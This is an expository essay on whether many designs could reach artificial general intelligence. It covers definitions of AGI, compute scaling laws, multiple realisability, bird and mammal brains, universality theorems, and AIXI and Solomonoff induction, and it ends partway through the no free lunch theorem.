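# Many routes to artificial general intelligence, and why promising designs fail to scale

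## What counts as a route to general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, including learning new ones. Building one was the original aim of AI research. Researchers have since produced many designs that performed impressively in demonstrations but stopped improving when given larger problems. In the 1990s a program that searched through possible chess moves beat the world champion, but search requires a great deal of computation when there are many possibilities, as Bennett (2025) explains in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* Similarly, Pennachin and Goertzel write in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* that Soar, a program meant to model human thinking as a whole, once seemed to aim for human-level AGI but then retreated to limited domains.

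Artificial neural networks are one family of designs that kept improving for years. They consist of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs fit the data. In 2015 Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, wrote that no one had yet obtained abstract reasoning or complex language processing from neural networks alone. By 2023 large language models were handling complex language well, and Goertzel (2023) conceded in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that part of his statement was no longer true. So even a specialist could not tell which designs would keep improving.

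### What "general" means

There is no agreed definition of AGI, and the choice of definition affects which designs look closest to it. Most definitions compare the machine with a person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a system that performs at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and scores AI systems on ten equally weighted broad abilities, taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence. The tests are adapted from the ones psychologists give to people. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, but both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

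In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a rival definition of general intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Suppose two programs play chess equally well, but one needed a hundred practice games and the other ten million. A performance test would rate them the same, but by Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent, provided that it did not start with more built-in knowledge of chess. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) discuss this definition in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They also prefer definitions based on learning, partly because one can measure how fast a system adapts to a new task, whereas a definition based on doing everything requires an endless list of tests.

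The two readings overlap, since learning is one of the things people do. A system that knew a great deal but could not learn would fail on both, so the zero for memory matters more than its 10% weight suggests.

### Designs and routes

A design (or architecture) consists of a system's components and how information passes between them. A route is a design together with the training method, data, hardware and research steps meant to bring it to AGI.

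Two projects can share a design but follow different routes. The transformer, a neural-network design from Google, is the basis of most large language models. OpenAI made GPT-4 by training a transformer on a huge body of text, and the finished model can use outside tools such as the mathematics program Wolfram Alpha. ERNIE's builders trained a transformer to use a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between named things. The ERNIE route would stall if it ran out of such facts, and that failure would count against this way of training transformers but not against the design itself.

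Hardware is part of the route for a similar reason. Bennett points out that neural networks are easy to run in parallel on chips first developed for computer games, while search tends to run one step at a time and so benefits less from those chips. A change in hardware alone can therefore make an impractical design practical.

Routes also differ in the order of their research steps. Wang's online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, still updated), describes teams that build separate functions and then connect them, teams that design the whole architecture before filling in the modules, and teams that start from one core technique and extend it. Each approach has different problems. For example, parts based on different theories may not fit together, and a single technique may not extend far enough.

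### Three grades of workability

To say that a route "works" can mean any of the following:

- It is workable in principle: it would reach AGI if time, memory and data were unlimited.
- It is feasible: it would reach AGI with resources that people can obtain.
- It is reachable: it is feasible, and researchers can find it by steps that give usable signs of progress.

AIXI, a mathematical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is the usual example of a design that works only in theory. It considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. A program of l bits gets the weight 2^(-l), so short programs, or simple explanations, count for more. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program has a weight of about one millionth. AIXI discards the programs that contradict its observations so far and picks the action with the highest expected reward across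 the rest. Genewein and colleagues treat it as the upper limit of machine intelligence. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (Rathi, 2022) explains that no computer can run AIXI because the list of programs is infinite and some of them never finish.

Hutter also described a reduced version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length l and stops each one after time t. It is computable, with a running time of about t·2^l. If l is 100 bits, roughly the space a computer needs to store a twelve-letter word, there are about 10^30 programs to try. A machine that got through 10^18 of them every second would need about 40,000 years to make one decision, and a program that described a human environment would have to be far longer than 100 bits. AIXItl, unlike AIXI itself, could run with unlimited computing, but it is nowhere near feasible.

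Brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in software, may be feasible but not yet within reach. Rathi uses the futurist Ray Kurzweil's estimate that 10^16 calculations per second would be enough to reproduce what all the regions of the brain do, and 10^19 to simulate the brain in full detail. The fastest supercomputer of 2021 ran at about 5 × 10^17. The lower estimate is very rough, but if it is right, the hardware already exists. When Rathi wrote, researchers had no way to scan a living brain finely enough to copy it. They have partial results, such as a model of the cerebellum that reproduced an eye reflex, but it is hard to say how much closer that brings them to reproducing a mind.

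Nobody can be sure that a route leads to general intelligence until someone has followed it to the end. The language-model route is the strongest candidate, because the error of these models falls in a regular way as their builders enlarge them, so the builders can check at each step whether they are making progress. Goertzel, in 2023, doubted that step-by-step improvement of language models would reach human-level AGI with "realizable amounts of compute resources". This objection concerns feasibility and leaves open whether language models would work in principle. Goertzel also allows that they could form a large part of some other system.

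Whether there are many routes to AGI depends on what one counts as a route. There are many in principle, but this fact is of little use. Goertzel and Monroe note in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* that with near-infinite computing power, a very short program could be close to optimally intelligent, and one can write any number of variants of it.

Feasible routes are much harder to count. Goertzel and Monroe believe there are "many different workable approaches to AGI". This is a claim about feasibility, because their subject is systems with limited resources. They derive it from their theory of how minds organise themselves, not from finished machines. The only firm example is the human brain, which shows that human-level general intelligence can run on modest resources.

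Some of these routes may not be reachable, and which ones are reachable changes as chips, data and theory improve. A researcher who says there are many routes and one who says there is only one may therefore both be right.

People easily confuse the grades, as in the dispute over whether human intelligence is general. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that it is not general at all, since people are bad at most conceivable tasks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that a brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that with finite time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. These last two claims are compatible, because Hassabis and Musk are describing what a brain can learn in principle, while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing what is feasible.

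### Compute, loss and the power law

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Loss is a model's average prediction error in training or testing, and lower is better. A language model predicts the next word or piece of a word, and its loss is high when it assigns a low probability to the one that comes next.

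When researchers train larger and larger versions of one design and plot the loss against the compute, the points often lie close to a curve of this form, known as a power law:

L = E + A·C^(-a)

L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the error that remains however much compute one adds, since nobody can predict every next word. A is the error above E at one unit of compute, and the scaling exponent, a, determines how fast that part of the error shrinks as compute grows.

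With the invented values E = 1, A = 2 and a = 0.3, one unit of compute gives a loss of 3, 10 units give about 2, 100 give about 1.5 and 1,000 give about 1.25. Every tenfold increase in compute halves the error above the floor, so each further improvement takes ten times as much compute as the one before and is half the size. If a were 0.05, a tenfold increase would remove only about 11% of that error. Small differences in the exponent add up over a large range of compute, so a design that is behind at small scale can overtake one that was ahead.

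AI companies have moved along such curves quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the last decade, a rate that produces a thousandfold increase in five years. Better algorithms, which reach the same result with less compute, add a further gain of about threefold a year. Combining these trends, Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" grows roughly tenfold a year, but they stress that the figure is uncertain.

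The power law summarizes measurements and doesn't guarantee that the next point will fall on the curve. Genewein and colleagues call such laws highly predictive over a limited range, but also cite cases in which the simple versions fail. We also can't tell from the loss which abilities a system has, because the loss is an average and can improve while one ability stays missing. For example, in scores published by Hendrycks and colleagues, the total more than doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero.

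### Inductive bias

A learner that sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 might expect 16 next, by doubling. The formula n² − n + 2 fits the same three numbers but gives 14. Because both rules fit the data, the learner needs some built-in preference to choose between them. A design's inductive bias is the set of built-in assumptions that make some patterns easier for it to learn than others. For example, convolutional networks, a neural design for images, treat a shape in one corner of a picture like the same shape in another, so they do not have to relearn it for every position. AIXI's preference for short programs is also an inductive bias.

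Goldfeder and colleagues conclude from this that generality is intractable. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method is best for every problem, and add that a system with finite energy does better if it spends the energy on fewer tasks. Their argument works against a machine meant to be good at all computable tasks. It is much weaker against AGI as defined above, because people also manage only a finite and biased range of tasks. Goertzel and Monroe remark that humans are far cleverer in three-dimensional space than they would be in seventeen dimensions. A design needs a bias that suits the world people live in, and the theorem does not establish how many designs have one.

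### The main families of design

The survey *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2014) distinguishes symbolic, emergentist, hybrid and universalist designs. Emergentist designs are mostly neural networks, but they also include programs that evolve by mutation and selection.

| Family | Where the intelligence is meant to come from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | Explicit symbols, and rules for combining them | Cyc, a large store of common-sense facts in a formal language |
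| Neural (emergentist) | The interaction of many simple units | GPT-4 |
| Hybrid | Subsystems of different kinds working together | OpenCog, which joins symbolic, neural and evolutionary methods |
| Universalist | A theoretically optimal agent, cut down until it can run | AIXI |

*A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) reports that symbolic designs are good at planning and reasoning but handle perception and changing environments badly. Hybrid designs, which combine symbolic and non-symbolic parts, are a response to this and were the most common kind among the systems it covered. The line between symbolic and hybrid designs is not sharp. ACT-R, a long-running model of human cognition, and Soar both combine the two kinds of parts, but only ACT-R's creators call their system a hybrid. Goertzel counts the later versions of Soar as hybrids anyway, and considers GPT-4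 somewhat hybrid when it can use Wolfram Alpha.

Bennett divides the field by what the program does. Search means building a solution step by step inside a given structure, as route-planning software does with a map. Its answers are exact and people can check them, but it takes a lot of computation when there are many possibilities. Approximation means adjusting a model until its outputs roughly match the data. Transformers work this way. They handle noise and large problems well but are unreliable and need a great many examples. Hybrids combine the two. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, searched through sequences of moves while neural networks estimated which were likely to win. Bennett's scheme is the more useful one for asking what happens to a design at larger scale, because search and approximation run into different problems.

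The language-model route leads today. Its developers train large neural networks to predict text and other data, train them further by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and give them tools. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent feats by frontier models includes translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

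## The argument that many designs could work

Many researchers think that designs quite unlike today's language models could also reach AGI. Their case has four premises:

1. What makes a system intelligent is what it does, so different mechanisms can supply intelligence.
2. Engineers and evolution have often achieved one function by different means.
3. Mathematicians have proved that very different machines can compute the same things.
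4. The more candidate routes there are, the more likely it is that at least one succeeds.

The first three premises concern how many designs could work, and the fourth turns that number into a probability.

### Intelligence as a function

Functionalism, a theory in the philosophy of mind, defines mental states by their causes and effects, just as a mousetrap is defined by catching mice, whether it uses a spring, glue or a cage. On this view, pain is whatever state results from injury and leads to crying out and wanting relief. The material makes no difference, so a computer could be in pain if it had a state with the right causes and effects.

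Multiple realisability is the thesis that different physical mechanisms can carry out the same mental function. Memory is probably multiply realisable, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, whereas water is not, because nothing but H2O is water.

Hilary Putnam introduced the idea into the philosophy of mind in 1967, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*. He was arguing against the identity theory, which holds that each kind of mental state is one particular kind of brain state. Putnam pointed out that mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain. If the identity theory is right, their very different nervous systems must share some physical state that occurs exactly when the animal is in pain. Putnam thought this was almost certainly false, and a single kind of mental state with two different physical bases would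 be enough to refute the theory.

In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the argument from mental states to whole sciences. If creatures with nothing physical in common can share a belief, then a psychological law about that belief has no single counterpart in physics. A physicist could only list the physical states that amount to the belief, such as one state in humans and another in octopuses, and no law of physics is about such a list. If Fodor is right, a theory of intelligence need not mention neurons.

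Critics reply that the supposed cases often share the mechanism that matters. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers describe minds in less detail than brains. Philosophers count two species as doing the same thing if both can see, but they count any small difference between the species' brains as a different mechanism. Bechtel and Mundale argue that when both are described at the same level of detail, the same function goes with the same mechanism across species. They also point out that neuroscientists worked out how the brain divides up the job of seeing by assuming that different species do it in a common way.

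Polger and Shapiro, in *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, set out four conditions that a real case must meet:

- One science puts the two things in the same category.
- Another science puts them in different categories.
- The features that lead the second science to separate them are among those that lead the first to group them.
- The difference is more than the ordinary variation between individuals.

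The wings of two crows do not count as different ways of making a wing just because they have different numbers of feathers. Shapiro's other example is a pair of corkscrews, one steel and one aluminium, that pull corks in the same way.

Real experiments can fail the conditions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one in which researchers rerouted the nerve signals from the eyes of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see, but did worse on visual tests than ordinary ferrets. Polger and Shapiro conclude that the function changed along with the mechanism, so the experiment does not show one function with two mechanisms.

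Shapiro turned the point into a dilemma in 2000. If two mechanisms share the properties that matter for a function, they are really one mechanism. If they share few of those properties, few laws will be true of both except "numbingly dull" ones, such as that all mousetraps can catch mice.

Defenders have better cases than the ferrets. Polger and Shapiro themselves denied in 2012 that our camera eyes and insects' compound eyes were a real case, but accepted in 2016 that they were. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa points to the reflex that keeps our view steady when we move our heads. The head grows between infancy and adulthood, so the body has to keep adjusting the mechanism to get the same result. Carrie Figdor adds that brain scans often show different areas active in different people doing the same task, or even in one person doing it twice.

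Multiple realisation was supposed to show that psychology can't be reduced to neuroscience, and Polger and Shapiro reply to Aizawa that nobody has thought this kind of variation shows that. Their reply may settle the philosophical dispute, but it matters much less for AGI, because an engineer doesn't need to know whether psychology reduces to neuroscience. AGI only has to perform about as well as people do, so a "dull" common function is enough.

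The objection is stronger when the premise is used to count workable designs. The philosopher Richard Fumerton thinks a few episodes of *Star Trek* are enough to show that creatures with other kinds of brains could have minds like ours. Polger and Shapiro reply that claims about what is possible also need evidence, and that the best evidence is actual cases. An imagined silicon mind supports at most the claim that such a design could work in principle. In *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, Mallatt and Feinberg (2021) defend a middle position on animal consciousness called constrained multiple realisability. There may be more than one way to build a mind, but only a few.

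### Flying machines and bird brains

Flight is the usual example from engineering. Aeroplanes get lift from air moving over fixed wings, and helicopters from spinning blades. A blimp floats because it is lighter than the air it displaces, and a rocket rises by throwing gas downwards.

Goertzel uses the comparison with flight to defend designs that imitate the mind without imitating the brain. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 072*, he explains that aeroplane builders learned from birds that wings and low weight were important. Flapping was awkward to engineer, so they fixed the wings in place and added separate propulsion. He thinks AI researchers can likewise find their own algorithms for the mind's main functions, such as memory and planning.

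The example is weak because wings and rotors obey the same aerodynamics. A helicopter blade is a wing that travels in a circle, so birds, aeroplanes and helicopters all use one principle. Blimps and rockets stay up by different physics, but they also do different jobs, since a rocket can leave the atmosphere and a blimp can't. Flight is defined loosely enough to include all of these, whereas an AGI would have to match people on most cognitive tasks at once. Far fewer principles might meet that demand.

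Animal brains are closer evidence, because they do think. Mammals and birds last shared an ancestor about 324 million years ago, according to the review *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*. In both groups, the brain region most involved in cognition is the pallium. In mammals it includes the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of tissue, while much of a bird's pallium consists of clusters of cells. Crows and parrots nevertheless perform about as well as chimpanzees on tests of complex cognition, with brains that weigh 1–25 grams, compared with roughly 400 grams for a chimpanzee's. *Avian pallial circuits and cognition* (Güntürkün, 2021) reports that songbirds and parrots have twice as many neurons per gram of pallium as mammals do.

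Despite this outward difference, the underlying mechanism may be the same. The neuroscientist Harvey Karten concluded in 1969 that the cells and circuits birds use for hearing closely resemble those in the mammalian neocortex. Polger and Shapiro (2017), in *Bird Brains*, therefore reject hearing in birds and mammals as a case of multiple realisation. On their reading of Karten, the types of neuron and their connections matter, but their arrangement in layers or clusters does not. They also lean provisionally towards the view that both groups inherited the structure from a common ancestor.

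Research from 2025 counts against that last part. *Research in Natural Intelligence* describes new studies as the clearest evidence yet that birds and mammals evolved their regions for complex cognition independently. In mammals, cells that start in the embryo's cortex region end up in the adult cortex. In birds, the forebrain reorganises itself as it develops, which the researchers had not expected. Biologists still disagree about which parts of the two brains correspond.

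The evidence that birds and mammals evolved their brain circuits separately supports many routes to intelligence but weakens the case for many designs. The same research found that the two groups had converged on similar neurons and connections, according to the abstract of one of the articles, *Constrained roads to complex brains*, which *mammals and birds took different paths* (2025) reprints. If each group evolved the circuit separately, the similarity suggests that few other workable circuits were available. The similarity would be little evidence of this if both groups had simply inherited the circuit from a common ancestor.

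Bird brains also suggest that one part of the design, the layered cortex, is not necessary for advanced cognition. *Conscious birds* explains that birds have layers and columns like those of the cortex, but only in the sensory areas of the pallium. The area that handles functions such as planning and self-control lies outside them. Güntürkün calls this area functionally equivalent to our prefrontal cortex, although the two do not descend from a common structure.

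Other features may be harder to do without. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four that evolved separately in both groups and calls them "hard-to-replace":

- a large number of neurons in the areas that combine information
- a region that works like the prefrontal cortex
- a dense supply of dopamine, a signalling chemical, to those combining areas
- similar patterns of neural activity behind working memory

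Two groups are a small sample, and these features could be necessary for intelligence in general or only for intelligence made of neurons.

The octopus is a more distant relative, whose ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, and most of its neurons are in its arms. Yet it also learns using neurons, as mammals and birds do. The philosopher John Bickle argues that the similarity extends to the molecules. Fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same chain of chemical signals to turn short-term memories into lasting ones. When experimenters altered a single protein in the chain, the animals could still form short-term memories but could not make them last. Aizawa replies that the proteins, and the genes that code for them, differ between species. Bechtel and Mundale's point about the level of detail applies here too, and the mechanism does look the same at the coarser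 level.

A defender can answer that all these animals inherited neurons from distant ancestors, and natural selection modifies what is already there. The fact that every animal mind runs on neurons is therefore almost no evidence against other materials or learning methods. That seems right, but animals are not evidence for those alternatives either. They show that networks of neurons can differ a good deal in layout and size and still support complex cognition, much as artificial neural networks with different designs can perform equally well.

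### What the universality theorems prove

Two mathematical results seem to make the choice of design unimportant. The first came from Alan Turing, who in 1936 described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. He proved that one such machine can imitate any other whose description is written on its tape. A system with this ability is called universal, or Turing-complete. Almost all programming languages are universal, and so is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on.

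If everything the brain does is computable, which some critics of AI deny, then any universal system could do it, given enough time and memory. Recurrent neural networks, which feed their own activity back in as input, are also universal, as Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, points out. It follows that a recurrent network can in principle carry out any learning method at all. (The proof allows the network to store numbers with unlimited precision, which no real computer can do.)

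The second result is the universal approximation theorem, which mathematicians proved in the late 1980s. It shows that a network with a single layer of units between the input and the output can, given enough units, match any continuous function as closely as one likes over a limited range of inputs. One unit can switch on at a certain input and a second can cancel it slightly further along, so that together they make a bump. Bumps of different heights, placed side by side, can trace any curve.

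"Enough units" can be a very large number. Ten bumps might roughly fit a function of one input. A function of two inputs requires covering a square, which takes 10 × 10 = 100 bumps. A black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 100 inputs, so covering every possibility this way would take 10^100 bumps, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Some functions need far fewer, and deeper networks often do better, but the theorem does not establish whether intelligence is one of the easier cases.

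The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the right network. It guarantees that suitable connection strengths exist, but a training method has to reach them from a poor starting point with a limited number of examples. Even a network that fits every example may be wrong on other inputs, like the learner that sees 2, 4, 8 and expects 14. So two designs can both be universal while only one learns anything useful.

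In his paper, Clune takes an illustration from the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman. If someone tried to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by keeping the ones that did best on IQ tests, all the bacteria would score zero, and the breeder would have no basis for choosing among them. Evolution did get from microbes to people, so a path exists, but the test can't help find it until the organisms are already about as clever as a child.

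Generality can even make the search harder. Clune and his colleagues have used neural networks to generate training material for other networks. In theory, their generator could produce any learning environment, including virtual worlds with sound and touch. Clune warns that this may leave too many possibilities to search. He suggests restricting the generator to worlds that obey our laws of physics, which would give up some universality for a better inductive bias.

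The theorems rule out the objection that a universal design could never represent some computable thought, however much time and memory it had. But they establish only that many designs, including the Game of Life, could work in principle.

### Better odds with more routes

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes several paths to intelligence well above the human level, including AI, brain emulation and the biological enhancement of people. He argues that having several paths should make us more confident that we will eventually reach that level, because if one is blocked we can still advance along another. Enhanced humans would not be AGI, but the same reasoning applies to routes to AGI.

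Suppose there are five routes, each with a 20% chance of success, and their outcomes are independent. Each route fails with probability 0.8, so all five fail with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 67%.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a single obstacle blocks all five routes, such as a need for more compute than anyone can obtain. If the obstacle is absent, each route has a 40% chance of success, so each still has a 20% chance overall (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). But the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 46%. Without the obstacle, all five fail with probability 0.6^5, or about 0.08, so at least one succeeds with probability of about 0.92, and the 50% chance of the obstacle halves this.

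| How the routes are related | Chance for each route | At least one of five | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 50% chance of a shared obstacle | 20% | 46% | Just under 50% |
| All succeed or fail together | 20% | 20% | 20% |

These percentages are invented, but the pattern is general. Every new route helps if the routes are independent, but a shared obstacle limits the gain. In this example, going from five routes to ten with a shared obstacle adds less than four percentage points, and no number of routes can lift the total above 50%. Research that removes the obstacle then helps more than another route.

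The calculation also depends on how one tells routes apart. If someone splits each of the five independent routes into two slightly different versions, gives every version a 20% chance and treats all ten as independent, the estimate rises from 67% to 89%, although no new approach has been added. Bechtel and Mundale's complaint about brains applies here too, because describing routes in more detail always produces more of them.

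Two routes can reasonably be counted as separate if they would fail for different reasons. Two companies that train similar transformers on similar text are following nearly the same route. A language model and a brain simulation are more separate, because a shortage of text would hurt only the language model and a lack of good brain scanners would hurt only the simulation. But both would suffer if compute stopped getting cheaper, so they are not fully independent.

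### Clune's and Goertzel's lists

Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs, divided the field into two main paths in 2019. On the manual path, researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence and then work out how to combine them. He lists dozens of candidate blocks, such as attention, memory and planning methods, and stresses that the list is far from complete.

Clune's alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, a learning process that produces general AI by itself. It has three parts, which he calls pillars. The first searches for good network designs, the second learns better ways of learning, and the third invents the environments in which the systems are trained. He considers the third the hardest and least studied.

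Clune gives two reasons for optimism about his approach. First, learned systems have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones, most clearly in computer vision, where programmers once specified which edges and textures to look for. Second, Darwinian evolution has already produced general intelligence from a simple process, which makes this the only approach "that we are certain can work". But evolution used what Clune calls "unfathomable amounts of computation", so its success doesn't show that the approach is feasible. He thought his approach was more likely to produce general intelligence first, but he was highly uncertain.

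An experiment by Clune and his colleagues shows the benefit of pursuing several paths at once. Their program POET generates obstacle courses and trains a simulated robot on each one, adding new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current robots. Robots often got stuck on their own course, and in many cases a robot trained on a different course replaced the stuck one and eventually did much better. The robots' tasks were simple and closely related, so this is only a small-scale illustration of Bostrom's argument.

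Clune mentions a third path, the "mimic path", which amounts to brain emulation. He doubts it will be the fastest, because it misses the shortcuts that come from keeping only the important principles.

Goertzel's essay *Three Viable Paths to True AGI*, which he discusses in the same interview, divides the options by how closely they follow biology:

- **Cognition level.** Researchers find an algorithm for each of the mind's main functions and let all of them work on one shared store of knowledge. Goertzel's own project, OpenCog Hyperon, takes this approach.
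- **Brain level.** Researchers simulate large parts of the brain with far more realistic neurons than those in today's neural networks, and perhaps with the brain's other cells as well.
- **Chemistry level.** Researchers fill a simulated soup with small programs that act on one another and produce new programs, as molecules do in chemical reactions. According to TubeGraph's summary of the interview, a separate AI would watch many such soups, shut down the less promising ones and add new programs based on what had worked elsewhere.

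The two lists match fairly well. Clune's manual path resembles Goertzel's cognition level, his mimic path resembles the brain level, and his AI-generating algorithms resemble the chemistry level, since both rely on a process like evolution. Two researchers with different backgrounds arrived at much the same three groups, which suggests that the number of distinct approaches is closer to three than to the number of projects.

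Even these three face obstacles, some of them shared. Goertzel's brain-level and chemistry-level paths both need huge numbers of operations to happen at once, which ordinary processors handle badly, so a failure to develop better hardware could stop both. Goertzel also says of the brain-level path that no instrument can yet record activity across large areas of the cortex in enough detail to reveal how the brain forms abstract ideas. Clune has not settled what an environment generator should be rewarded for.

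Transformer language models, the leading route, do not fit neatly into either list. People designed the transformer by hand, as on Clune's manual path, but a language model learns most of its abilities from data. Goertzel left deep neural networks off his list because he doubted they could reach human-level AGI on their own.

Clune also allows that the manual path may need only a few building blocks, as when physicists have replaced many pieces of theory with one simpler framework. His two main paths would then merge without either failing, because a system that learned everything from a few basic principles would look more like an AI-generating algorithm, and he would count it as a success for that approach.

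## The argument that one principle underlies all intelligence

Clune's suggestion that a few basic principles might replace a long list of building blocks has a stronger form, in which there is only one. People who hold this view may mean any of three things:

- One principle describes all intelligence.
- One algorithm produces it.
- One missing idea is all that keeps us from building it.

A single principle, that shorter is better, defines the best route between two towns, but many algorithms can find that route, and they work in different ways. Before anyone had invented a fast one, programmers might have needed one more idea or several to build a useful route finder. Similarly, someone can accept that one principle covers all intelligence and still expect many designs to reach AGI.

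### Predicting with every possible program

The best-developed single principle comes from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who worked out in 1964 how an ideal predictor would continue any sequence of data. His method, Solomonoff induction, gives each program of l bits the weight 2^(-l) and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the programs that fit the data so far. AIXI takes its weighting of programs from this method.

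Suppose the data so far are 0101 and only three programs exist, with lengths invented for this example. A 3-bit program prints 0 forever, a 5-bit program repeats 01, and an 8-bit program prints 0101 and then 1 forever. The data rule out the 3-bit program. The other two have weights of 1/32 and 1/256, a ratio of 8 to 1, so the chance that the next bit is 0 is 8/9.

According to *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024), if the shortest program that generates the data is N bits long, Solomonoff induction makes fewer than N errors and then predicts perfectly. Each wrong vote eliminates programs that held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and the correct program keeps its weight of 2^(-N), so the total can halve only about N times.

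### From prediction to action

AIXI extends the method from predicting to acting. In Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), each program is a possible environment, which takes the agent's action as input and returns an observation and a reward. For every plan, AIXI calculates the total reward in each remaining environment up to some future time, multiplies each total by that environment's weight, and adds the results. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest weighted sum.

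Suppose two environments remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12, so the first has four times the weight of the second. Going left earns a reward of 1, but only in the 10-bit environment. Going right earns 3, but only in the 12-bit environment. The weighted rewards are 4 × 1 = 4 for left and 1 × 3 = 3 for right, so AIXI goes left. If the reward for going right were 5, AIXI would go right, even though the 12-bit environment is less likely.

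Hutter thinks there are strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. But he concedes that no agent can have guarantees as strong as those for prediction. An agent, unlike a predictor, may make a mistake it can't recover from.

The principle also depends on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Changing the language adds only a fixed amount to the limit on prediction errors, but it can matter much more for AIXI. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI behave very badly. They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory, so the single principle has many versions.

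Some of the programs that AIXI considers never finish, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them. A computer that ran more and more programs for longer and longer would eventually settle on the right action, as Hutter notes, but nobody could ever be sure that it had.

AIXItl avoids this problem by limiting programs to length l and running time t. Each program proposes an action and estimates the resulting reward. A bad program could be chosen because its estimate is too high, so AIXItl first checks every possible proof up to a fixed length and keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate. At each step, it runs the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. There can be about 2^l of these programs, so each step can take about t·2^l time.

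The search for proofs happens only once but takes even more computation. If the programs have up to 100 bits and the proofs up to 200, there are about 10^30 times as many proofs to check as programs to run.

But AIXItl is itself a short program. Hutter's theorem means, roughly, that if any program within the limits can solve the problems of AI and justify its estimates, AIXItl can solve them too. A short program for general intelligence may therefore exist, but AIXItl is far too slow to use.

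### Powerful predictors must be complex

Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proves a limit on what short programs can predict. For any predictor, one can construct a sequence in which each term is the opposite of the predictor's guess, so the predictor is always wrong. The sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because the program that generates it is just the predictor plus an instruction to reverse its guesses.

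Suppose the predictor is 1,000 bits long and the instruction takes 50. Then a 1,050-bit program generates a sequence that this predictor never gets right, even with unlimited time and data. By the same reasoning, a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a complexity of 10,000 bits must itself be about 10,000 bits long. The theorem doesn't apply to Solomonoff induction, but only because no computer can run it.

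Legg also proved that the most powerful predictors, though they exist, cannot be identified mathematically. Beyond a complexity that he put on the order of 1,000 bits, nobody can prove that any particular program is such a predictor. He concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

This is less damaging to the hope for a short general algorithm than it appears, because the sequences that cause the problem take an extremely long time to compute. Legg's paper describes one short predictor that eventually learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to produce, which probably includes anything we would want to predict. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and uses one that matches the data to predict the next bit. But after only 50 bits this already takes about 5 × 10^30 steps, or about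 160,000 years on a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second.

Legg's limit applies to the finished predictor, not to the program that trains it. A short training program can produce a very complex predictor given enough data. The theorem rules out a short program that can learn everything without outside help.

### The no free lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues cite the no free lunch theorem against generality. The theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, depends on the strong assumption that every possible way of labelling the data is equally likely. Under that assumption, all learners have the same average accuracy on examples they have not seen. If there are two labels, that accuracy is 50%.

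Suppose a learner knows that email A is spam and email B is genuine. It must now label email C, which looks very like A. Only two possibilities fit what it has seen:

| Email A | Email B | Email C | Learner that guesses "spam" | Learner that guesses "genuine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Genuine | Spam | Right | Wrong |
| Spam | Genuine | Genuine | Wrong | Right |

If both rows are equally likely, each learner is right half the time. The resemblance between A and C doesn't help, because the theorem assumes that similar emails are no more likely than dissimilar ones to share a label.

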